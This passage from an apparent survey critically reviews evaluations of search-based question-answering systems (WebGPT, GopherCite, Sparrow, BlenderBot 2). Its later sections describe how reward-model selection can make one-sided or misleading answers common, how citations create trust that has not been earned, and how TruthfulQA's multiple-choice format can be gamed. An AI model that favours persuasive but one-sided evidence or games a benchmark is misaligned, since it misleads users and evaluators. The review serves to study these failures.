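The researchers conclude that training on comparisons was essential, since a model that only copies its demonstrators would not normally beat them. As a rough check, a 56% preference is a lead of 0.24 on the reward model's scale, and choosing among 64 attempts had added about 0.75. If these differences can be added, as the scale assumes, a single answer from the behaviour-cloned model would trail the demonstrators by about 0.51 and win only 37% of the time. So choosing among 64 attempts probably accounts for the whole lead. The contractors submitted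 one answer each, after about 15 minutes of work.

The second test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answer to each question. Reddit answers rarely cite anything, so the researchers removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers to make the two harder to tell apart. They also hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions, in case those instructions led raters to favor things that ordinary readers don't care about. The new raters got a single page of instructions. They judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would be more helpful to the person asking, and were told to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. They preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time.

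Nakano and colleagues consider the 56% result more meaningful than the 69%. Answers without references are hard to check, even with a search engine, and minimal instructions make it unclear why raters chose one answer over another. WebGPT's style still differed from Reddit's. Some Reddit answers contained links that raters had been told not to open, which may have counted against those answers. People also go to ELI5 for original, simplified explanations, which the raters weren't asked to look for. Many questions there get only a few low-effort replies, so the highest-voted reply may be a weak basis for comparison.

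### GopherCite's answers against people's

Menick and colleagues also counted each tie as half a win. On Natural Questions, they compared GopherCite's answers with the dataset's reference answers, each shown with the Wikipedia paragraph that annotators had chosen as evidence. Raters preferred the best version of GopherCite 49.5% of the time, which is effectively an even split for a sample of 115 questions.

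This test measured the evidence as well as the answer. When the researchers showed the same reference answer with a sentence picked by word-matching, raters preferred it to the version with the annotators' paragraph only 34.5% of the time. The answers were identical, so the weaker evidence must explain why the figure was about 15 points below an even split.

For ELI5, the comparison was again with the top Reddit answer, but only where that answer contained a link. The researchers merged GopherCite's answer, quotation and web address into one piece of text to make it look more like a Reddit post. Raters preferred GopherCite's version 42.9% of the time.

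| System and questions | Human answer | How raters saw the system's answer | System preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, ELI5 | Written by contractors using the text browser | With references | 56% |
| WebGPT, ELI5 | Highest-voted on Reddit | References removed | 69% |
| GopherCite, Natural Questions | Reference answer with annotators' paragraph | With its quotation | 49.5% ± 7.8 |
| GopherCite, ELI5 | Highest-voted on Reddit, if it contained a link | Quotation and link merged into the text | 42.9% ± 7.4 |

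WebGPT's Reddit result is 26 points higher than GopherCite's, but Menick and colleagues warn against comparing the two. Their filter kept only questions that somebody on Reddit had answered with a source. It also dropped questions whose human answer was unusually long or short by GopherCite's standards, and those for which the ELI5 forum came up among the top search results. The remaining questions were better posed than average, which helped the model, but the human answers were also better than average. The two tests also used different raters and instructions, and only one of them showed sources, so either system could be the better one.

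Even within GopherCite's test, the preferences are hard to interpret. Raters often chose answers for their structure rather than their content, and one said it was hard to choose when both answers gave much the same information in different words. GopherCite's answers were also shorter on average than the Reddit ones, despite the length filter.

To compare Sparrow fairly with GopherCite, Glaese and colleagues had the same raters judge both systems' answers to GopherCite's 121 ELI5 questions. Raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time (90% interval, 56% to 70%). Sparrow's answers had scored slightly lower than GopherCite's on being supported and plausible, so people do not necessarily prefer the better-supported answer.

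### What was already wrong with ELI5

Both laboratories paid raters rather than using an automatic score. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) had shown why an automatic score would not work. Its system retrieved Wikipedia passages and wrote a paragraph-length answer with a 486-million-parameter model. The system reached the top of the public leaderboard for ELI5, but the paper showed that this ranking meant little.

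The leaderboard used ROUGE-L, which rewards an answer for containing the same words in the same order as a human reference answer, with gaps allowed. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0 on the validation questions, higher than two established retrieval systems, which scored 16.1 and 18.5. The researchers' own system scored 24.4, while the longest human answers scored 21.2 when compared with the other human answers. Yet when volunteers compared the system's answers with those long human answers, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and the rest were ties.

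Counting ties as half raises the 14% to 23%, which Nakano and colleagues compare with their own 69%. They note that the earlier system used much less computation than even their smallest model. The two tests also compared the systems with different Reddit answers, the longest in one and the highest-voted in the other, but it is hard to attribute a 46-point gap to that alone.

More worryingly, a system that had topped a leaderboard for retrieval-based answering made no visible use of what it retrieved. Krishna and colleagues replaced its retrieved passages with random paragraphs from Wikipedia and had people compare the two sets of answers. In one setting, people chose the answers written from relevant passages 40% of the time and those written from random ones 33% of the time. In another, with more randomness in the writing, they preferred the answers written from random passages by 37% to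 31%.

One reason is that the earlier system could answer largely by remembering similar questions. Crowdworkers checked a sample of 300 validation questions and found that 81% had a paraphrase in the training set. WebGPT's test questions come from the same dataset and may have the same problem, although WebGPT trained on only 5,711 ELI5 demonstrations, compared with about 270,000 training examples for the earlier system.

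A high preference score on ELI5 doesn't show that searching helped. A version of the model that received random pages would have been a useful control in both of WebGPT's preference tests.

Krishna and colleagues found human evaluation necessary but difficult. Their volunteers, mostly computer science students, struggled to judge answers on unfamiliar subjects and took about two minutes per pair. References and a ten-minute procedure partly solve this problem. WebGPT's Reddit test had neither, so much of the difficulty must have returned.

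### Trivia with and without browsing

WebGPT's test on TriviaQA compares performance with and without the web. TriviaQA questions have short answers that a program can check, but WebGPT writes paragraphs. Nakano and colleagues therefore trained a copy of GPT-3 on 256 examples to read WebGPT's output and extract a short answer. They trained another copy in the same way but gave it only the questions. WebGPT gave one answer per question, with no selection by a reward model, and the browser blocked trivia websites.

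The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly. UnitedQA-E was one version of the best existing system.

| Questions | GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with WebGPT's answer | UnitedQA-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.7% | 69.5% | 68.9% |
| Question also in TriviaQA's training set | 75.9% | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| Neither question nor answer in the training set | 39.0% | 52.4% | 44.3% |

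Browsing added about 11 points overall and 13 on the entirely new questions. The two copies of GPT-3 were the same size and trained on the same number of examples, so the gain is fairly clean evidence that the web text helped.

UnitedQA-E did better than WebGPT on repeated questions and worse on new ones. The researchers suspect this is because WebGPT was trained on far fewer TriviaQA questions. But GPT-3 alone also did much better on the repeated questions, with only 256 examples, so those questions are probably easier or more widely discussed. WebGPT also used far more computation than UnitedQA-E and could search the live web, while UnitedQA-E was limited to a fixed collection of documents.

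### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. When Lin and colleagues introduced it, the best model they tested was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for people. The benchmark also scores whether an answer is informative, and a refusal to comment doesn't count as informative.

WebGPT's answers were truthful 75% of the time, and both truthful and informative 54% of the time. All three sizes of WebGPT beat every GPT-3 model on both measures. WebGPT's share of answers that were both truthful and informative also rose with model size, unlike GPT-3's.

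GopherCite did badly on the benchmark. Menick and colleagues had raters judge the same answers in two ways. In one, raters saw the answer with its quotation and judged whether it was plausible and supported. In the other, they saw the answer without the quotation, along with the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was truthful and informative.

| System | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative | Supported and plausible |
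|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, best of 64 | 75% | 54% | 21% | Not measured |
| Gopher with a prompt | 31.0% | 21.2% | 9.8% | Not applicable |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 22.4% | 22.2% | 0.2% | 59.3% |

GopherCite scored about the same as Gopher, the model it started from, on the combined measure, but almost nine points lower on truthfulness alone. Gopher sometimes gave uninformative answers that could not be false, while GopherCite, which its developers trained to answer every question, almost never did (fourth column). The training replaced these non-answers with definite answers, most of which were false.

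The last column also gives a lower bound on how often GopherCite's answers were supported but false. Of all its answers, 59.3% were plausible and supported, and 22.4% were truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also plausible and supported, at least 36.9% of all answers were plausible, supported by their quotation, and false.

### Supported by a slogan

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that correctly reports the company's advertising slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, based on a correct description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported.

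Neither source is unreliable. The quotation is about what an advertisement or a novel says, but the answer drops that qualification and presents the content as fact. The answer "Its slogan promises wings" would have been true. Menick and colleagues therefore say that future systems need, among other things, to qualify their answers more carefully.

Raters rejected some answers that came with quotations. For a question about the lines on one's palm, GopherCite used a humorous article and told the user they were "a heartless pig". Raters judged this answer implausible, unsupported and untrue.

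TruthfulQA calls for an unusual number of denials, which are hard to support with a quotation because people rarely write articles to say that something doesn't happen. In *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of the benchmark, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) point out that its questions concern misconceptions, so a negative answer is often the right one. They report on the audit's project page that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones.

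In such cases, an excellent quotation supports the false answer and no good one supports the true answer. Menick and colleagues add that this tempts raters to stretch the instructions, since "wings" fits the everyday sense of "supported" closely enough for them to justify approving it. The reward model then learns from those approvals.

This doesn't completely excuse the Red Bull answer, though. "Caffeine" would also have been true, and many pages would support it. A system that looked for a literal answer could often have found another true one.

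### Why WebGPT did better

Nakano and colleagues attribute WebGPT's result to reliable sources, because Bing filters its results and their instructions told demonstrators and raters to favour trustworthy references. Bing's filtering can't explain much of the difference from GopherCite, which used Google. The instructions could, since Menick and colleagues passed documents to the model from any source and made no attempt to deal with untrustworthy ones. But better sources would not have prevented the answers about Red Bull and the firemen.

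Another difference in the raters' instructions probably mattered more. WebGPT's raters accepted a claim if a reliable reference backed it *or* if it was common knowledge, so a model trained on their choices can state without a reference that an energy drink won't make anyone fly, and not be penalized. GopherCite's raters had to reject an answer unless its evidence convinced them of all of it. They were also told to reject known falsehoods, but evidently still approved the answer "wings".

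Length may also have helped WebGPT, because a paragraph, unlike a one-word answer, has room to mention that a belief is a superstition. TruthfulQA is designed for short answers, so before scoring, the researchers cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, then removed any unfinished sentence. This left 74 answers empty, about 3% of the total across the three model sizes. Empty answers count as truthful but uninformative.

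Cutting answers off at 50 tokens probably left many more of them nearly empty. WebGPT's answer about "bad" words, for example, spends its first two sentences leading up to the question, and the limit would remove everything after them. WebGPT almost always tried to answer TruthfulQA's questions, yet 21% of its answers were truthful but not informative, and such openings are a likely reason. The 75% score for truthfulness is therefore somewhat inflated. The 54% score for answers that were both truthful and informative may be too low, since the informative part of some answers would have come after the cutoff.

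Different people, working for different laboratories, judged the answers of both systems. OpenAI scored plain GPT-3 automatically, using a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues report agrees with people 90–96% of the time on models it was not trained on. That method was unsuitable for WebGPT's style of answer, so even the gap between WebGPT and GPT-3 compares a human score with an automatic one.

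Non-answers and strict raters could explain much of the 53-point gap in truthfulness between WebGPT and GopherCite. They explain less well the 32-point gap on the combined measure, where an empty answer gets no credit. Nobody varied the possible causes one at a time, but the treatment of common knowledge seems the best single explanation because it fits the kind of mistake GopherCite made. WebGPT's ability to write its own queries may also have helped, since GopherCite sent the question to Google unchanged, and a question built around a myth tends to bring up pages that repeat it.

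WebGPT still scored well below the human score of 94% on TruthfulQA, and it sometimes quoted highly unreliable sites. Nakano and colleagues think this happened because TruthfulQA's questions are unlike the ELI5 questions they trained it on, and they propose training on questions chosen to be difficult. Menick and colleagues likewise suggest having people or models search for questions that expose such failures, so that raters see the failures before the system is finished.

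### How often Sparrow was right

TruthfulQA's questions are chosen to elicit false answers, so a score on it doesn't estimate how often a user would get one. To try to measure this more directly, Glaese and colleagues had people ask factual questions and follow-ups in 200 conversations, half with Sparrow and half with the prompted Chinchilla model, which had no access to search. They didn't tell the participants about Sparrow's rules or ask them to provoke the model.

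Some of the researchers then checked every reply against outside sources. They rated each one false, mostly false, unsure, mostly true or true, and judged the evidence separately. They left out small talk and replies they were unsure about. About 80% of Sparrow's replies were true or mostly true. Sparrow's replies were fully true 63% of the time, compared with 44% for the model without search, with margins of error of four to five points.

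This is one of the few tests from the period that checked whether a conversational system's factual claims were true, rather than whether its own evidence supported them. However, the researchers were grading their own system, and they could usually have told which system they were grading because Sparrow's evidence appeared with its replies. Dropping the replies they were unsure about may also have removed some that were false but hard to refute. The improvement over Chinchilla can't be credited to search alone, because Sparrow was also trained with reinforcement learning and chose among eight replies.

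The researchers describe the study as small and coarse. They published the transcripts and ratings, and say it is not hard to make Sparrow give an incorrect answer.

### TruthfulQA since 2022

Many later papers used TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test, although it was not originally designed as one. The usual format has one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones. Lin and colleagues had written many of the answers as paraphrases of each other to help with scoring free-form answers, so a model can guess the correct option without knowing the facts. Suppose a question about goldfish memory offers "three seconds", "a few seconds", "under five seconds" and "several months". Only one option can be correct and the first three mean nearly the same thing, so "several months" is the best guess even for someone who knows nothing about goldfish.

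In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that simple rules of this kind could in theory score 79.6% without the model seeing the question. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), the benchmark developers' response to a draft of his post, introduced a version that pairs each correct answer with a single incorrect one, and compared models on both versions. Nearly all the models did better with two options, whereas they should have done worse if they had been exploiting the extra options in the original. The older results are therefore probably sound, at least for the models tested.

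The new version has its own cues to which answers are true. Namjoo and colleagues trained a very simple classifier on six features of the answer text, including length, hedging and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They also cite a 2025 study in which a small language model reached 83%, again without the questions. They removed the pairs with the strongest cues, which left 476 of 790.

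None of this directly affects the results of WebGPT and GopherCite, because both systems wrote their own answers and people judged them. *HalluLens* (2025) makes a criticism that does affect them, which is that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or out of date. GopherCite's raters were shown those references. The effect was probably small in 2022, when the list was only months old, but a system that searches today could find a newer fact and be marked wrong for it.

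The benchmark has also become easier for models. According to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model compared, was probably close to human level on the two-option version, though nobody had measured human performance on it. Larger models no longer repeat more misconceptions, the pattern that made TruthfulQA famous. The most capable models now often score highest, and even models without fine-tuning seem to improve with size. Chat models do considerably better than equally capable models that were only pretrained, so training after pretraining has evidently stopped them from repeating much of what was in their pretraining data, which in 2021 seemed as if it might require search.

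Search still helps with facts that a model doesn't know. In the 2026 study of over-searching by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, search raised nine models' average accuracy on answerable questions by 13 points. This is close to the 11 points that GPT-3 gained from browsing on TriviaQA, although the questions and models are too different for more than a rough comparison. Even with search, the newer models failed on almost a third of the answerable questions.

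## How citations persuade raters and readers

WebGPT's raters often preferred its answers to human ones, but in the training comparisons they judged those answers by references the model had chosen. Nakano and colleagues relied on these references to make rating practical, and they also described the main objection to them. If raters reward answers with convincing references, training favours such references even when they do not fairly represent the evidence.

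### Why training can favour one-sided evidence

Suppose someone asks whether a herbal tea helps people sleep, and studies disagree. One answer cites two studies that found an effect and concludes that the tea works. Another cites a review and says the results are mixed. Each answer is supported by its sources, so a rater who checks only for support may choose the first because it is clearer.

If enough raters do this, the reward model learns to give answers like the first a higher score, and best-of-n sampling then makes them much more common. Suppose the model gives a one-sided answer in one attempt out of ten, and the reward model always ranks such answers above balanced ones. The user then gets a one-sided answer 34% of the time with best-of-4, 81% with best-of-16 and 99.9% with best-of-64. These numbers are invented, and a real preference would be less consistent, but they show that selection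 alone can make misleading answers common, even if the model has no intention to mislead.

Training can go wrong even when the reward model predicts the raters perfectly, because the raters are working from incomplete evidence. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not fix this. Overoptimization is a different problem, in which the reward model's scores stop matching what raters prefer.

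Nakano and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable and questions become more difficult or subjective. There is much more contrary evidence to omit when answering a question about diet or politics than one about the boiling point of water.

One-sided selection is also easy to confuse with two other problems that citations can cause. These problems need different remedies because a reader would have to do different things to notice each one.

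| Problem | What goes wrong | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided selection | The cited pages support the answer, but the answer omits pages that contradict it | Search for other evidence |
| Unsupported citation | The cited page does not contain the claim | Open the page and read it |
| Unearned trust | The reader believes an answer more because a citation is there, whatever the page contains | Check the citation before relying on the answer |

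### WebGPT and leading questions

Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of one-sided selection in WebGPT's habit of accepting the assumptions in a question. They ran a small experiment on this, using 10 conspiracy theories and 10 common misconceptions. For each, they wrote a skeptical, a neutral and an affirming question, and gave all 60 to the three sizes of WebGPT. (Their published list actually has 21 topics.)

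| Topic | Skeptical question asks | Neutral question asks | Affirming question asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | Whether it might have been faked | For its date | What motive the government had for faking it |
| Nero | Whether he really killed himself | Whether he killed himself | Where he lived once he had faked his death |
| Carrots | Whether they could really improve night vision | Whether they improve night vision | How many to eat for better night vision |

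The researchers checked the central and specific claims in each answer. They marked the answer as inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of these claims. At all three model sizes, affirming questions tended to produce inaccurate answers more often than the other two kinds. If that pattern is real, people who hold a false belief get worse answers than people who doubt it, because they are more likely to ask the affirming question.

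The researchers also recorded whether each answer endorsed or rejected the belief. An answer that began by endorsing it and then called it a myth counted as a rejection. All three models rejected the beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the larger models did so by a wider margin. The wording of the question had no clear effect on this.

Nakano and colleagues call the evidence on accuracy suggestive and the sample too small for firm conclusions. With 20 questions of each kind, one model's error rate on each kind has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so even a 20-point gap between two kinds could easily be due to chance. Pooling the three models helps less than it seems, because they all answered the same questions.

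The questions also differ in what they ask for. The neutral question about the moon landing asks for a date, which is in any encyclopedia. The affirming question asks for the motive behind something that never happened, so the only accurate reply is to reject the question. Some of the extra errors may therefore come from the difficulty of the questions rather than their stance.

The experiment also cannot show that rewarding convincing references caused the errors, because all three models used a reward model to choose among several answers, and the researchers did not try the questions on a version that gave a single answer without one. The largest model chose among 64 answers and the smallest among only 4, yet the largest rejected the false beliefs by the widest margin. That would be unexpected if more selection simply produced more agreement with the user, although the models also differed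 in size.

Another small test suggests that answers can be one-sided even before a reward model is involved. The researchers asked the behaviour-cloned model "What does a wedding look like?" 64 times. Twenty answers contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture (one Vietnamese, one Indian and two Croatian). Eight noted that there is no standard wedding, but seven still included a typically Western detail. The researchers suggest that the pretraining data, the search results, the contractors and their own team may all have contributed. Debiasing the reward model alone would not remove a slant that comes from the search results.

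### Four search engines in 2023

By early 2023, several companies offered search engines that wrote answers with numbered citations, much as WebGPT had. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) measured how often citations failed to support the attached claims in four of them: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat.

The researchers collected answers to 1,450 queries from late February to late March. Seven hundred were questions that people had typed into Google. The rest included ELI5 questions, how-to queries, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. For 150 of the ELI5 questions, they queried the engines as soon as the question was posted on Reddit, before a search engine could have indexed the thread.

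Thirty-four trained annotators from Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged the answers, taking about four minutes for each one that had citations. They first rated how fluent and useful the answer seemed, each from 1 to 5. Then they judged whether the citations on each sentence together supported all of it, and whether each citation supported its sentence. Two citations that each supported half of a sentence both counted as good if together they covered the whole. Usually one person judged each answer, but three people judged a sample of 250, and pairs of annotators agreed at least 82% of the time on that sample.

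Liu and colleagues required a citation for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. WebGPT's raters accepted common knowledge without a citation.

| Engine | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence | Similarity to source text (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% | 44.1 |
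| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% | 28.6 |
| Average | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% | 31.3 |

On average, about half of the sentences lacked full support, and one citation in four did not support its sentence. Without YouChat, the average share of fully supported sentences rises to 65% across the other three engines. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while the others declined almost none, so its scores come from a somewhat different set of questions.

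In one such error, an answer cited a NASA page for the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet. The page actually reported that researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. The two claims sound alike, and a person who asks what the telescope has discovered lately is unlikely to know the difference.

Support was worse when the web had no ready-made answer. Citations fully supported 63.4% of the engines' sentences for Google queries that have a short answer in Wikipedia, but only 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the engines write unsupported sentences when the retrieved pages do not answer the question.

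### Useful answers with worse citations

The engines that annotators found most useful had the least accurate citations. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between perceived usefulness and the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. They conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The four pairs of averages in the table give a correlation of −0.96 by themselves, so the figure appears to be based on four products rather than thousands of answers. The products differed in many ways, and their usefulness ratings spanned only 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The correlation doesn't show that people liked an engine's badly cited answers more than its well-cited ones.

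The researchers' explanation is plausible, though. They asked annotators to copy out the sentences in each cited page that supported the claim, and measured how closely the engine's wording matched them. BLEU, the score in the last column, counts shared sequences of words. Engines that stayed closer to the source had more accurate citations (a correlation of 0.80, again across engines). A page nearly always supports text copied from it, but that text may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, producing an answer that was accurately cited but of little use.

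Annotators rated usefulness before they judged the citations, so their ratings are close to the impression of a reader who has not checked anything. Such a reader would have rated YouChat highest, even though its citations supported only one sentence in nine. This counts against the idea that people simply reward citations wherever they see them. Because an answer can seem useful with hardly any support, a developer who trains only on impressions of usefulness will not necessarily get more citations or better ones.

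### How much citations add to trust

Nakano and colleagues also worried that users might trust the trained model too much. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its answers looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations. People often rely too readily on automated advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Users could therefore accept the errors of a system that is usually right and always looks well sourced. The danger is greatest on questions unlike those WebGPT was trained on, where it can make more mistakes than a person would.

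Glaese and colleagues measured trust using the same 200 conversations they used to compare the accuracy of Sparrow and the prompted Chinchilla model, which could not search. Participants talked to both systems in random order and rated the AI's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale after each conversation. The researchers made every reply take at least six seconds so that a difference in speed would not affect the ratings. Participants rated Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of conversations, compared with 54% for the model without search.

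The 15-point difference is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. But, like the difference in accuracy, it can't be attributed to evidence alone. More of Sparrow's replies were true, so participants may have trusted it more because its answers were better rather than because of the quotations beside them.

To separate these explanations, an experiment has to keep the answers the same and change only the citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from March 2024 that came close to this. About 300 people recruited online each asked ten questions of their own choosing. GPT-4 answered, and the program cut the answers to three sentences. Participants were randomly assigned to see no citations (108 people), one (96) or five (101). Among those who saw citations, 110 got relevant web pages and 87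 got pages found for other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The citations appeared as bare numbers, and hovering over a number showed the web address. Even the relevant pages were not GPT-4's sources. The program searched Google for the finished answer and attached the top results without checking that they supported it. The experiment therefore tests for unearned trust by measuring how people respond to the appearance of a source.

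Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without any, even when the citations were random, although they trusted random citations less than relevant ones. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The researchers had expected more citations to increase trust, and they suggest that a single source may be enough to reassure people.

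The effect was small. Their analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the three groups with the spread within each, gave an F of 10.23 over about 3,040 ratings. This implies that the number of citations explained about 0.7% of the variation in trust. Most of the rest presumably came from the questions, the answers and people's general attitude to chatbots.

This analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, although a trusting person will probably give high ratings throughout. If two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the corrected F would be about 2.8, slightly below the 3.0 needed for significance at the 5% level. The experiment therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that citations raise trust regardless of what they contain, and it suggests that the rise is modest.

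### How often readers check

Ding and colleagues also recorded when participants used the mouse to check a citation. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once, and those shown five citations were more likely to check. Hovering was enough to reveal the address, so some of these people may never have read the cited page.

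Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The researchers predicted this from a philosophical account of trust as the absence of monitoring, in which someone who trusts a mechanic does not watch the repair. On this account, doubt leads people to check. But checking could also lower trust if the citation turns out to have nothing to do with the answer. Because participants chose when to check, the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

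Combining this rate with the 2023 audit gives a rough idea of how many bad citations go unnoticed. If one citation in four fails and readers check one in ten at random, then 25 of every 100 citations are bad and readers check only 2 or 3 of those. The share of bad citations they check could be higher in practice, because readers seem to check the answers they already doubt, and people deciding about their health or money probably check more than paid participants asking whatever comes to mind. However, Liu and colleagues warn that users may not open the sources of an answer that sounds confident.

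Raters have more reason than ordinary users to check citations, since checking is part of their job. A reward model trained on their choices can therefore discourage citations that don't support the claim, even if users would never notice them. It can't discourage one-sided selection of evidence, because even a careful rater can't tell from the displayed extracts what the model left out.

### The case for references

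Without references, raters would have to work out whether each claim in an answer is true. Nakano and colleagues consider this much harder than checking whether references support the claims, and more likely to produce inconsistent ratings.

WebGPT is easier to inspect than GPT-3 because it keeps a record of its browsing. An inspector could use the record to check whether the model selected evidence one-sidedly, for example by opening a page with contrary evidence and not quoting it. Raters could not make this check because they saw only the quoted extracts.

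Citations also let outsiders audit a product. Liu and colleagues could find errors in the four engines because the engines gave citations. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which gave no in-line citations at the time. A few dozen annotators can expose a product's faults even if hardly any of its users open a link. But an audit measures how often a product fails, which doesn't help someone about to act on a particular answer.

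Glaese and colleagues make a similar case for showing users evidence so they can decide whether to believe a reply. They add that judging only a model's text misses its effect on readers' beliefs. People with strong opinions often keep them despite good contrary evidence, so an accurate citation can also fail to persuade when it should.

### Debate as a remedy

To counter one-sided selection, Nakano and colleagues suggest debate, a training method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Models look for evidence on both sides of a claim, so that a human judge no longer depends on what one model chose to show. Applied to the question about herbal tea, it might go like this:

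1. The first model claims that the tea helps people sleep and cites two studies.
2. A second model searches for evidence against the claim and cites three larger studies that found no effect.
3. The first model replies, perhaps by pointing out that those studies used a weaker dose.
4. A person decides which side made the better case, and training rewards that side.

Omitting the three studies is now risky for the first model, because its opponent gains by finding them. The person only has to follow the argument, without searching or knowing the subject. The opponent can also point out that a quotation was taken out of context, which a rater who sees only the extract cannot detect.

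Glaese and colleagues use one of their own discussions to show why several steps may be necessary. Four of them discussed whether Sparrow had replied acceptably to a user who asked for help finding a boyfriend. One objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it had not, and the first agreed. A fourth then noticed a flaw the others had missed, which was that Sparrow had unnecessarily brought up its own gender by saying it was "clearly not a male". Each of the earlier judgements would have made a poor training label. The researchers think capable models could supply such corrections.

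Debate still depends on the judge, because a model that has learned to persuade can raise doubts about a true answer as well as a false one. Contrary evidence also doesn't help if the search engine ranks it too low to be found. The extra reading would add to the ten minutes that a WebGPT comparison already took. Glaese and colleagues think debate needs to be combined with cooperation, in which people and models clarify what they mean before arguing about it.

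Early experiments with human judges had produced mixed results by 2022. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries. Parrish and colleagues found that showing people explanations for possible answers did not make them more accurate. The two results are compatible, since someone can notice more flaws without getting better at deciding which answer is right. Both experiments tested only a single step of debate, so they could not show whether a reply from the other side, which the argument for debate depends on, would have helped the judges.

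## Releasing a searching chatbot to the public: BlenderBot 2 and 3

In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website, where any adult in the United States could talk to it. Meta later published several million messages from those conversations. The chatbot was developed from two earlier systems, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, which had already shown many of the same errors.

### BlenderBot 2: two networks and a memory

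Facebook AI (2021) released BlenderBot 2 on 16 July, five months before WebGPT, and called it the first chatbot to combine web search with a long-term memory.

BlenderBot 2 searches using two networks built by Komeili and colleagues. One generates a search query, and the other writes the reply. In their experiments, the second network received five web pages and combined them as FiD-RAG does. This lets a reply draw on several pages, but the network can also mix up their contents. When asked about the song "Bodak Yellow", the model named Bruno Mars as one of the people who worked on it. Mars had worked with Cardi B, who recorded the song, but only on other songs.

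To train both networks, the researchers collected a dataset called Wizard of the Internet, made up of 9,633 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. In each pair, the "apprentice" played a character with an interest such as tennis. The "wizard" had a search engine and clicked on any sentences that seemed useful before writing a reply. Wizards searched in 85% of their turns. Their queries were used to train the query generator, and their replies to train the second network. Only 8.6% of the searches led to Wikipedia, which most earlier datasets of this kind had used as their sole source.

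The memory stores facts about the people in the conversation. *There is no rose without a thorn* (Lee, Shim and colleagues, 2022), an independent study of BlenderBot 2, describes how the memory works. A summariser condenses what a person has said into short notes, and the program saves any that are new. Before replying, it retrieves the relevant notes and encodes them the same way as web pages. Crowdworkers produced the training data for this by holding several conversations and pretending that hours, days or weeks had passed between them.

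Search improved Komeili and colleagues' model on every question they put to crowdworkers, who rated about 760 replies from each version.

| | Without search | With Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 66.5% | 76.1% |
| Engaging | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Knowledgeable | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Factually incorrect | 7.1% | 5.3% |

The first three differences are three to five times their standard errors. Search was added mainly to reduce factual errors, but the drop in those errors is only about one and a half times its standard error and could be due to chance.

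An automatic test measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token of the human's reply. A perplexity of 17 is like choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. The model's perplexity was 17.4 without search, 16.3 with Bing, and 10.6 when the researchers gave it the sentences the wizard had clicked on. This suggests that search brought about a sixth of the possible improvement. The test is harsh, though, because a good reply based on a different page would look nothing like the wizard's.

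### What an outside team found

Lee and colleagues talked to BlenderBot 2 themselves and sorted its mistakes by where they arose. They mostly give examples rather than counts, so the study shows what kinds of error occurred but rarely how common each was.

- No search: asked about the film *Doctor Strange*, the bot gave a wrong answer without searching. It seldom searched on the first turn, which the researchers attribute to training conversations that open with small talk.
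- Right page, wrong reply: asked for the real name of Faker, a professional gamer, it wrote a good query and found pages with the name, but didn't use it.
- Wrong page: it searched for Lionel Messi's current club and found an article that assumed he would move to Inter Miami, which was not true at the time. The researchers met few cases like this.
- Facts in a table: it found the right page but could not use information laid out in rows and columns.
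- Counting: it correctly answered that Einstein had three children, then described them as two sons and two daughters.
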